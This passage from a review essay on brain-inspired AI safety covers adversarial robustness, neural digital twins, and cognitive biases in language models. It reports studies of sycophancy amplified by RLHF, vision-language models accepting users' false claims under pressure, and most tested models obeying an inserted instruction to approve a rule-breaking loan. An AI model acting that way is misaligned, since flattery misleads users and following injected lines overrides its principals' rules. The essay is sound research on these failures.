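L_task is the error on the task, D measures how much the two sets of responses differ, and λ sets how much weight D gets. A network and a brain have different numbers of units, so D often compares patterns of similarity. If a monkey's neurons respond alike to two pictures of boats but differently to a boat and a face, the network's units should do the same.

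Dapello and colleagues trained a network using recordings from 188 sites in macaque IT cortex, made while the animals viewed 2,880 pictures. Under attack, it was 20.9 percentage points more accurate on similar pictures than the same network trained without the recordings, and 11.1 points more accurate on a different collection of photographs. Its behaviour also became more like people's. An earlier team used recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 and improved accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5 points.

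These are real interventions because they compare networks with and without the brain data. But the attacks on the IT-trained networks were tiny, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002, or about a quarter or half of one brightness step. The usual ImageNet test allows four steps. VOneNet also did well against weak attacks. The roadmap adds that most such studies compare their networks with ordinary ones rather than with networks trained to resist attack, which is the comparison that matters for safety.

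The roadmap examined this in simulations where an adversarially trained "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A "student" network learned either from labels alone or from labels plus the teacher's internal responses. The student saw only unaltered examples, as a network trained on ordinary brain recordings would.

On simple artificial data, with the smallest training set, students that learned from labels alone got 45% right under attack. Matching the teacher's responses to ordinary examples raised this to 62%, so students can gain some of a teacher's robustness this way. Training the student on attacked examples, known as adversarial training, gave 68%. Combining the two methods added at most about one percentage point to adversarial training alone. By the roadmap's estimate, developers could get a gain of that size by roughly doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training.

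When the researchers repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10, noise in the teacher's responses reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. Real recordings are very noisy. A brain may also be a worse teacher than the one in the simulation, because small optimised changes to a picture can strongly shift the activity of single IT neurons. A network that copied those neurons perfectly could also copy their sensitivity.

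The roadmap concludes that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow". It puts more hope in new algorithms inspired by an understanding of how the brain forms its representations. That hope is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that brain data will make AI robust.

### How much data a digital twin needs

The roadmap proposes getting around the noise with a sensory digital twin, a network trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to any picture or sound. Once the twin works, researchers can run unlimited experiments on it, and its predictions won't have the random variation of real neurons.

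A typical twin has a shared core, which turns the picture into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which weights those features to predict that neuron's response. The usual measure of success is the share of explainable variance that the twin predicts. Explainable variance excludes the part of a neuron's activity that varies even when the picture stays the same.

Pooling ten studies, the roadmap found that this share rises with recording time t along an S-shaped curve:

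share = σ(a · log t + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constants a and c depend on the species and brain area. Extending the curves to an 80% share gives about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, which could be enough for macaque V1, but V4 would probably need implants or recordings over several days.

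The core is harder to learn than these numbers suggest. If it captures only 70% of the explainable variance, no amount of recording from a new neuron will push the prediction above 70%. In the roadmap's fit to one set of mouse data, the slope a was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data for the readout would therefore take about 185 times as much for the core (2^(1.13/0.15)).

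Researchers can reduce the recording time needed from each new animal by pooling data from others. In one study, a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

However, these estimates mostly come from natural images, and the test images resemble the training images. A twin could predict 80% of the variance on such images and still mispredict the response to an attacked image, which is what matters for robustness. The twin is also an artificial network and could have weaknesses that the animal lacks. The roadmap recommends recording how brains respond to adversarial examples as well as clean ones. As far as its researchers knew, nobody had yet trained a network purely to imitate neural data on a large scale and then attacked it.

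A human twin will take longer to build because surgeons rarely place electrodes in the human visual cortex, and each point in a brain scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The roadmap suggests starting with a macaque twin and adjusting it with human scans.

### Do more brain-like models resist attack better?

Hoak and colleagues compared 144 existing vision models' resistance to AutoAttack with their scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library for comparing models with biological vision. Some benchmarks measure neural alignment, or how well a model's internal activity matches brain recordings. Others measure behavioural alignment, or how closely a model's answers match people's. A third group, called engineering benchmarks, mostly measures accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures.

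The table shows the share of the variation in accuracy under attack that each group's average score explains. Attack budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Average score | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural alignment | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural alignment | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of these relationships is statistically significant at the largest budget, which is still only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. At the smaller budgets, scores on engineering benchmarks predict resistance to attack better than neural alignment does. The relationships have also weakened as the sample has grown. In an earlier version with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues found that neural alignment explained up to 13% of the variation and engineering benchmarks up to 27%.

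Hoak and colleagues also examined each benchmark separately, as well as the averages. Under the strongest attack, the neural benchmark with the clearest positive relationship with robustness was one that compares models with V2, the area after V1, on pictures of natural textures. Models that go by an object's shape when its shape and texture conflict, as people usually do, also tended to be more robust. Among the neural benchmarks, those based on human brain scans tended to have the most negative relationships with robustness. Many behavioural benchmarks were also negatively related to robustness at the two larger attack budgets.

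Hoak and colleagues conclude that developers could make models more robust by improving their scores on the right benchmarks, but their correlations don't establish this. Testing 105 benchmarks at three budgets gives 315 correlations, and about 16 would look significant at the 5% level even if none were real. The pattern for shape and texture is probably too coherent to be just chance, but adversarial training could explain it. Some of the 144 models had undergone such training, and the most robust models formed a tight cluster with similar benchmark scores. If adversarial training makes a network both robust and more reliant on shape, the two will correlate even if relying on shape does nothing to stop an attack.

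The weak averages don't prove that brain-likeness is useless either, because the benchmarks may measure it poorly. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several very different models were effectively tied for first place. On one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, which, taken at face value, would make them fully brain-like.

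Höfling and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test based on how brain regions relate to one another. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant areas worse still. This profile is similar from person to person. A model of V1 should have the same profile, so it should predict higher areas less well than V1. Models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on this test, and none matched the profile as closely as two people's brains match each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest ordinary scores but matched the profile poorly for most regions.

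A model can therefore predict brain activity well without working as the brain does. A high alignment score is not good evidence that engineers have copied the mechanism relevant to brain-inspired safety, so a weak correlation between such scores and robustness gives little reason to think the mechanism wouldn't help.

### Early vision and resistance to false claims

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) links brain-likeness to a different kind of robustness. The researchers tested whether vision-language models would abandon what a picture shows when a user insists on something false, such as that a visible dog isn't there. They gave twelve open-weight models 6,400 false claims each and pressed further whenever a model disagreed. Individual models ended up accepting between 3.7% and 99.5% of the claims.

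The researchers then measured how well each model's image-processing component predicted human brain scans. Models that better matched early visual cortex (mainly V1 to V3) tended to accept fewer false claims, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was close to zero for regions that respond to faces, bodies or words. Shah and colleagues suggest that accurate low-level vision helps a model resist misleading text.

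The idea is plausible, but twelve models is a very small sample. One of the paper's statistical methods puts the correlation between −0.74 and −0.03, which just excludes zero. Another gives a p-value of 0.071, which misses the usual threshold even though it counts only correlations in the predicted direction. The correlation was also the strongest among the six brain regions tested. The paper's most striking result, a correlation of −0.60 for claims that a visible object is absent, is not statistically significant after correction for the 30 combinations of region and claim type.

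Individual models fit the pattern poorly. Qwen2-VL-2B matched early visual cortex best but accepted 73% of the claims, while Gemma-3-1B matched it less well than most and accepted 42%. All the claims were false, so a model that always disagreed would have looked perfectly resistant without using the picture. SmolVLM-500M, the most resistant model, accepted 0.0% of claims before the extra pressure. It may have checked the claims against the picture, or it may simply tend to disagree. Adding true claims to the test would distinguish between these explanations.

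Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation. They propose training a model's visual part to match early visual cortex more closely and testing whether the model then accepts fewer false claims. Even a positive result would show only that the model better resists pressure from text, not that it could resist an altered image.

### Do robust networks see as people do?

Conversely, networks might become more brain-like as they become more robust. There is some reason to expect this, because adversarially trained networks are the most effective for designing pictures that change what people see.

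Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested the idea with recordings from two macaques. For a pair of categories such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of neural responses that best separated the two. This sum gave each picture a score for how strongly the neurons favoured "car" over "plane". They computed the same kind of score for a network and correlated the two sets picture by picture. Unlike error consistency, this measure can detect agreement about which pictures are hard even when neither observer makes a mistake.

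Noise in the recordings lowers any such correlation. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves. In simplified form, the corrected correlation between observers A and B is

r_corrected = r_AB / √(r_AA · r_BB)

where r_AB is the correlation between a half of A and a half of B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between the two halves of the same observer. If r_AB is 0.2, r_AA is 0.4 and r_BB is 0.9, the corrected value is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

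The two monkeys' scores had a corrected correlation of 0.57 with each other. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 standard networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training had made the networks more like one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, but no more like the monkeys. They seem to have converged on a way of resisting attack that is different from the monkeys'. More accurate networks also matched the monkeys less well.

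These results come from about 100 neurons in each of only two monkeys, which looked at the pictures without classifying them. Reznik and colleagues avoided these limits by testing people's choices in the November 2026 experiment introduced in the opening section.

To make each picture, they gave two of their four adversarially trained networks different target categories from a list of eight, such as lion for one and container ship for the other. A search program then adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, to minimise

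−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability that the first network gives to its target A for picture x, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to its target B. The total is low only if both networks give their conflicting targets high probability. In earlier work on simpler datasets, researchers had changed pixels directly, and the pictures that two robust networks classified differently often looked like nothing to people. Using BigGAN kept the new pictures object-like.

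The experiment used 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of the six possible pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures with no time limit and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each picture.

The four networks predicted people's choices on these pictures only about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time. Ambiguous pictures do not explain the gap, because the networks matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time when all ten agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people said they were certain.

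The design forced the four scores to average about 50%, but any one network could score higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people choosing according to one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The other three would have averaged about 38%. No network stood out in this way in the real experiment.

The same four networks matched people's judgments 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make two other networks disagree. The 17 robust networks that had no part in making the pictures did about as well on average. The best of them matched people 73.2% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. However, nobody had optimised the pictures against any of the participants, and pictures aimed at one particular person might expose odd errors in people too.

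Among the 17 networks, those that resisted attack better did not match people detectably more closely. The test could have missed a moderate relationship because it included so few networks, and the networks also differed in training data and design. Still, the result agrees with what Qian and colleagues found in monkeys.

The explanation may be that adversarial training constrains a network mainly near its training photographs. It trains the network to keep its answer when each pixel in a photograph changes by up to, say, four brightness steps. It puts almost no constraint on how the network classifies images that fall between those small regions, such as a picture that is part lion and part ship. Two networks can therefore be equally stable near every photograph and still draw the line between categories in very different places. People seem to draw it in roughly the same place as one another,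 for reasons that this kind of training doesn't capture.

Robustness to small changes and human-like perception are therefore separate properties, though they overlap. In the earlier work on simpler pictures, people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one, so adversarial training seems to bring machines somewhat closer to human vision. But developers can't infer one property from a test of the other. A network could keep answering "lion" under every small change an attacker is allowed to make to a picture in which every person sees a ship.

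## Tests of machines trained on human text and choices

Fitting networks to brain recordings is still mostly laboratory work, but every large language model already learns from human behaviour. Language models are therefore the natural place to check whether machines inherit human failures.

### How a human bias could get in

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some of that text records biased choices, such as a shopper praising a price because the label showed a higher one crossed out. A model that predicts such text well has to predict the bias too. The same collection includes psychology textbooks, which describe the famous biases and give the correct answers. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to make an error, to describe it or to avoid it.

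Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers and often on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers and β is how reliably raters pick the better one. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and raters pick that one 60% of the time. With β = 1, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of agreeing.

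The language model then learns to earn reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this stage, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the model agreed with users half the time at first, its odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/τ). At τ = 1 it ends up agreeing 60% of the time, like the raters. At τ = 0.1 training amplifies the raters' mild preference, and the model agrees 98% of the time.

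*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. A model initially drifts towards agreement if answers that agree with the user earn more reward on average than answers that disagree. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration tested. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing ratings in which people tended to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

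Training can also remove a bias through the same arithmetic. If 60% of raters prefer the unbiased answer, training pushes the model towards that answer just as strongly. Training on ratings therefore tends to amplify errors that most raters share and reduce errors that only a minority make.

Developers can also correct the ratings, for example by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for comparisons that a bias has probably affected. With a low β, the formula predicts a nearly even split whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has very little effect on the reward model. This method only works if developers can tell which comparisons are suspect.

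### Which stage of training matters

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each separately on its own set of example instructions and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instructions.

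The grouping was loose, however. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by instructions 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. The two models also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than their training text. The result was similar for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

Pretraining may influence which biases a model has, but those biases may not appear until after fine-tuning. One of the tests measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero when they had only been pretrained. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 in the same direction as humans, and OLMo scored 0.32 in the opposite direction.

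Studies that follow one model through its training also find large increases in bias after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) added misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer, to questions that OLMo-2 could answer. The cues flipped 5.3% of the model's answers after pretraining and 57.7% after fine-tuning on examples. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses a different measure of bias, which need not match human errors. In Olmo-3-7B, this measure rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning on examples to 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

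Reward models are meant to capture human ratings, but they also partly reflect earlier training, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama start out favoring different values from those built on Gemma. Training on more preference data narrows the gap.

### Emotional stories and slanted descriptions

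Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories barely affect models' rule-based decisions. They used nine cases with a clear right answer. In one, a loan application must be rejected because the applicant's credit score is 672 and the minimum is 680. One version adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds an irrelevant passage of similar length, about a botanical garden for example. A third version raises the score to 700 to check that models change their decision when they should.

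The test covered eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). The effect size, Cohen's h, was 0.003, which Chun and Elkins compare with a human range of 0.3 to 0.8.

The finding about the models is solid, but the comparison with people is weak. The human range comes from earlier research on other tasks, including gain-loss wording and jurors told to disregard evidence, and nobody tested people on these nine cases. A clerk with a rule sheet giving a cut-off of 680 might also ignore the story. Seven of the eight models also complied with an inserted direct instruction to approve regardless, so an attacker who can add such a line doesn't need a sad story.

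Models are less consistent when no rule settles the answer. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles flipped 28.6% of decisions on average. The table shows the range across the three models in the paper's main comparison (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), next to the flips caused by a plain paraphrase.

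| Change to the description | Decisions flipped | Flipped by plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasising different values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Emphasising short-term or long-term effects | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid wording | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Much of the instability is therefore ordinary sensitivity to wording, which vividness does not increase. The researchers also slanted each description against the model's original choice, so the test is closer to an attack than to a sample of normal rewording. Some of the rewrites arguably change the facts too. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a careful person might reasonably treat those two posts differently.

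### Gains, losses and anchors

Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran a cleaner test of gain-loss wording in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026). They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and worded the same odds in two ways, such as a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

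The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but switched it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". People similarly find surgery less attractive after reading how many patients die. In the disease problem, by contrast, talk of deaths makes people more willing to gamble. The effect differs here because the loss wording describes the risky action itself.

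In a smaller follow-up, restating the probability in a standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. A developer can easily make this fix, but it is much harder to apply to everything a human adviser reads.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, also published in October 2026, found a less human pattern. The study put 30 management scenarios to seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with five scenarios for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. The score is

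s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the trigger, n is the number of points on the answer scale, and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, was the only bias that went in the same direction as in people. It averaged +0.16, about a sixth of the scale, and was positive in all seven models. Framing averaged −0.34, about a third of the scale in the opposite direction to people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to keep investing in a failing project were also reversed in every model. However, there were only five scenarios for each bias, so these averages could be due to the choice of scenarios.

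A model whose score is the reverse of the human one isn't always making the opposite error. Kraishan notes that a model would produce the loss-aversion result if it picked the option with the best average outcome. Earlier work with the same collection of scenarios found biases in the same direction as people's, and it is unclear whether newer models, different scoring or the small sample explains the difference.

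More reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as biased when it answered at once as when it first wrote several hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so much longer reasoning might still help. Telling models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect.

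Warning a model about a bias can even make it less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias. A prompt warning that the order of options is irrelevant made choices much less dependent on position, but the equivalent warning for biases of judgement, such as anchoring, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

Huang and colleagues also used a simple classifier to examine the internal activity of the two open models. It could tell with 97.8% accuracy whether a prompt had encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut or to doubt it. The two kinds of prompt used different words, which the classifier may have picked up on, so this is weaker evidence of an internal "bias direction" than the accuracy suggests. Adjusting the activity along that direction is a better test, and it reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%.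 For judgement biases, though, the adjustment also lowered Qwen's scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 points.

### A famous problem and its edited version

One difficulty with all these tests is that the models have probably read about the biases. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, using Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes fast decisions for other software. Jev returns a probability for each option and selects the most probable one, rather than writing text. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in the autumn of 2026 and gave Jev both the original and an edited version of most problems.

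The table shows the results for framing. The original version is the disease problem. The probabilities are approximate because they are calculated from Jev's reported confidence.

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing the gamble, 1981 | 28% | 78% |
| Jev choosing the gamble, original problem | 0% | 3% |
| Jev's probability for the gamble, original problem | 5% | 39% |
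| Jev choosing the gamble, edited problem | 0% | 0% |
| Jev's probability for the gamble, edited problem | 31% | 21% |

Jev's choices showed almost no framing effect, only because the gamble's average probability stayed below 50%. The probabilities moved by 34 points in the direction seen in humans on the original problem and by 11 points in the opposite direction on the edited one. These shifts matter because software often acts on the probability, for example by passing a case to a person when it falls below 80%.

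The edited problem makes it doubtful that Jev had inherited the human framing effect in a hidden form, though a tester who used only the original problem could conclude that it had. A plausible explanation is that many texts describe how people respond to the disease problem, so a model can associate the deaths version with gambling without a general tendency to gamble over losses. The tester would then be mistaking a remembered result for a real bias.

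Familiarity with a test problem can also hide a bias. The conjunction fallacy is mistakenly judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 responses, but it answered the edited version incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

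Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove memorisation. In their follow-up, Jev was wrong 54% of the time across 30 further conjunction problems, always right on eleven and always wrong on nine. If someone drew two of these problems at random, there would be about an 11% chance that Jev always got the first right and the second wrong, even though neither is famous. The framing test had only one edited version, so the reversal there could also come from some detail of the new wording. The study does show that a single problem, famous or not, is a poor test of a bias.

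### When human error is the aim

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur to predict human choices, including mistakes, whereas most developers see human bias as an unwanted side effect. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned a version of Llama on Psych-101, a text dataset of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did.

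A good model of this kind could replace people in safety tests, for example to check whether a chatbot's wording would steer its users. It would be just as useful for designing such manipulation. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to steer people using a much smaller network fitted to human choices.

Critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is becoming a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching human answers can't show that the processing is human-like, because a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs.

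Centaur can still be useful for prediction despite these objections, but they limit what it can contribute to the brain-inspired safety argument. Premise 2 requires an identifiable cause of human robustness, and a model that only predicts choices doesn't identify one. A model without the right mechanism may also predict wrongly in new situations, which matters because manipulators look for tactics that nobody has tried.

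Many researchers skip the special training and ask an ordinary language model to play a participant. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) rebuilt 12 well-known experiments and ran them on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. One of its measures compares effect sizes in models and people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two sets of effects are unrelated. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.27, while an ideal repeat of the experiments with human participants would score about 0.93.

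Most of the models could recognise the experiments but failed to reproduce the results. Disguising the studies had little effect on a separate measure of whether models and people showed the same effects at all, changing it by at most about five points. Textbook knowledge may therefore shape answers in some settings but have little influence in others.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, breaks down the failures. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. On the disease problem, the simulated participants often chose the sure option under both wordings, as Jev did. Adding details such as age and occupation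 helped slightly, and adding a life story made no difference on average.

Other evaluations are more favourable. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites large replication projects that found strong correspondence between simulated and human effects, but warns that the prompt can produce such agreement. The 12 rebuilt experiments are a small sample, and the models were mostly small or inexpensive. Still, it is risky to assume that a simulated person shares a particular human weakness without testing for it directly.

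### Which biases carry over

Anchoring is the best candidate for an inherited failure. It shifted answers in the same direction as in humans in all seven models Kraishan tested, and it also appeared in Jev. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. Raising the sum from 3 to 9 lengthened the average sentence by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months in the experiment with legal professionals that inspired the test. The cases and answer scales differed, so the comparison is rough, but the machine's bias seems weaker. Gain-loss wording makes advice more cautious, which also resembles a human effect.

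Other human biases appear much weaker in models or may be absent. Emotional stories had almost no effect on rule-based decisions, and models' choices barely show the classic switch between the sure option and the gamble. Jev chose not to put more money into a failing project in all 2,000 responses, although mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing by 5 to 9 points.

Some weaknesses look less human. In Huang and colleagues' test, models picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% expected by chance. People are sensitive to order too, but in two of Jev's conjunction problems, reversing the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The reversed framing effects and the tendency to follow a one-line instruction to ignore the rules also have no obvious human counterpart. A safety test limited to known human biases would miss these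 weaknesses.

Newer models often do better on the classic tests, though not consistently. Studies that Imperatrice and colleagues review found anchoring, conjunction errors and framing effects in GPT-3.5, and far fewer intuitive errors on trick questions in ChatGPT than in its predecessors. In Zhang and colleagues' test, gain-loss wording changed 63% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but GPT-5 (33%) was slightly more sensitive than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29%). The only model from late 2026 in these tests is Jev, which is specialised, so the tests don't show how the strongest current models behave.

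None of this proves that the shared biases came from people. The direct test would be to remove biased human choices from the training data and see whether the model's bias shrinks. Itzhak and colleagues came closest, but they swapped whole datasets without isolating the biased parts. For oversight, where the biases came from matters less than whether human reviewers share them, since an irrelevant number in a file would probably shift a reviewer's estimate in the same direction as the model's.

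## Whether human failures defeat the argument

In their roadmap for brain-inspired safety, under the heading "Are Humans Safe?", Mineault and colleagues write that people wage war, show systematic biases, favour their own groups and rely on mental shortcuts that let others manipulate them. They accept that a naive copy of the brain's architecture would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. Using an admirable person as the template would not reliably prevent this, because the copy might have inaccurate physical details or different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives.

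Mineault and colleagues propose copying the brain selectively, reproducing useful properties such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate while avoiding known pitfalls. They expect this to be easiest when engineers copy what the brain computes or the algorithm it uses. With a simulated brain, engineers would have to find and suppress unwanted traits inside a working mind, perhaps with tools for interpreting neural networks. They call this approach speculative.

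A flaw in one part of human thinking is no reason to reject another part, so selective copying answers the crudest form of the objection. But engineers can only select what makes people robust if they know what it is. Premise 4, that no equally dangerous flaws are copied too, therefore depends on premise 2, that human robustness has an identifiable cause. The evidence for premise 2 is thin. In the most direct test, a simulated visual cortex resisted attack less well than a mathematical filter that was not based on monkey brains.

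### When strengths and flaws come apart

Some human flaws come from limits that a machine need not share. Radiologists looking for nodules often miss other abnormalities because their attention is on the nodules, whereas a program can run a separate search for each kind of abnormality. Clinicians apply their own rules inconsistently, but a formula fitted to their judgements gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same.

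Other flaws come from a sound rule with the wrong setting, so an engineer can keep the rule and change a number. Expecting slow movement does little harm in a machine with a good sensor, and an engineer can set the threshold for reporting a rare target according to how serious a miss would actually be.

Separating a flaw from a strength is harder when the flaw is the strength itself, which someone else has learned to exploit. In the ten-round trust game, investors responded to early generosity, which helped them cooperate but also let an adversary win their trust and then stop repaying. Suppose an engineer protects a machine investor by letting it send only 5 of its 20 units per round. The most it can lose in a round falls from 20 to 5, but because the experimenter triples whatever it sends, the gain the two players can share falls by the same proportion, from 40 to 10. Finding out how the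 partner has treated others might be a better defence, but that adds to the human trait rather than separating its good part from its bad part.

The four routes of imitation differ in how much selection they allow.

| Route | Human flaws the machine may acquire | Can engineers leave them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying architecture | Those that the copied principle itself produces | Mostly, because they can change its settings and choose the training data |
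| Fitting models to brain recordings | Weaknesses of the recorded neurons, such as sensitivity to small optimised changes | Only partly, because the recordings do not show which responses make people robust |
| Training on human behaviour | Systematic errors that many people in the data share | Sometimes, by correcting the data or adding rules, but only for errors they know about |
| Simulating a whole brain | All of them, if the simulation is faithful | Not beforehand, so they would have to edit or restrain the finished mind |

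Selective copying is therefore most credible when engineers copy very little, such as a single design principle. But a single principle may leave out whatever makes people robust. Mineault and colleagues warn that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety, and that relying on the higher-level description alone may miss crucial details. A whole-brain simulation avoids that risk because it copies everything, including the flaws.

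As another way to select what AI learns from people, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, propose aligning it with explicit principles instead of observed behaviour, because people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms and rather bad at acting on them. Most people would agree, for example, that two descriptions of the same outcomes should get the same answer, yet many break this rule when given the disease problem. Rodemann and colleagues add that some errors in human data, such as those from unrepresentative samples or people's tendency to agree, do not shrink as the dataset grows.

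*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that AI should learn how people reason as well as what they decide. But it accepts that useful AI doesn't always need this, and recommends starting with narrow uses in which an AI acts as someone's delegate. How closely an AI should mirror people probably depends on its job. A delegate that books travel should share its owner's tastes. A program that reads mammograms, however, should detect cancers even when a radiologist would miss them. Even the delegate should usually avoid copying its owner's mistakes, so it needs a principle for distinguishing mistakes from tastes.

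### Do people behave sensibly only in familiar conditions?

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, made a stronger claim that threatens premise 1 (that people are robust where current AI is not). Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small, poorly defined region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour around it, rather than being mostly reliable with rare bugs. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes a description of the human as "a really badly designed AI" that has only passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

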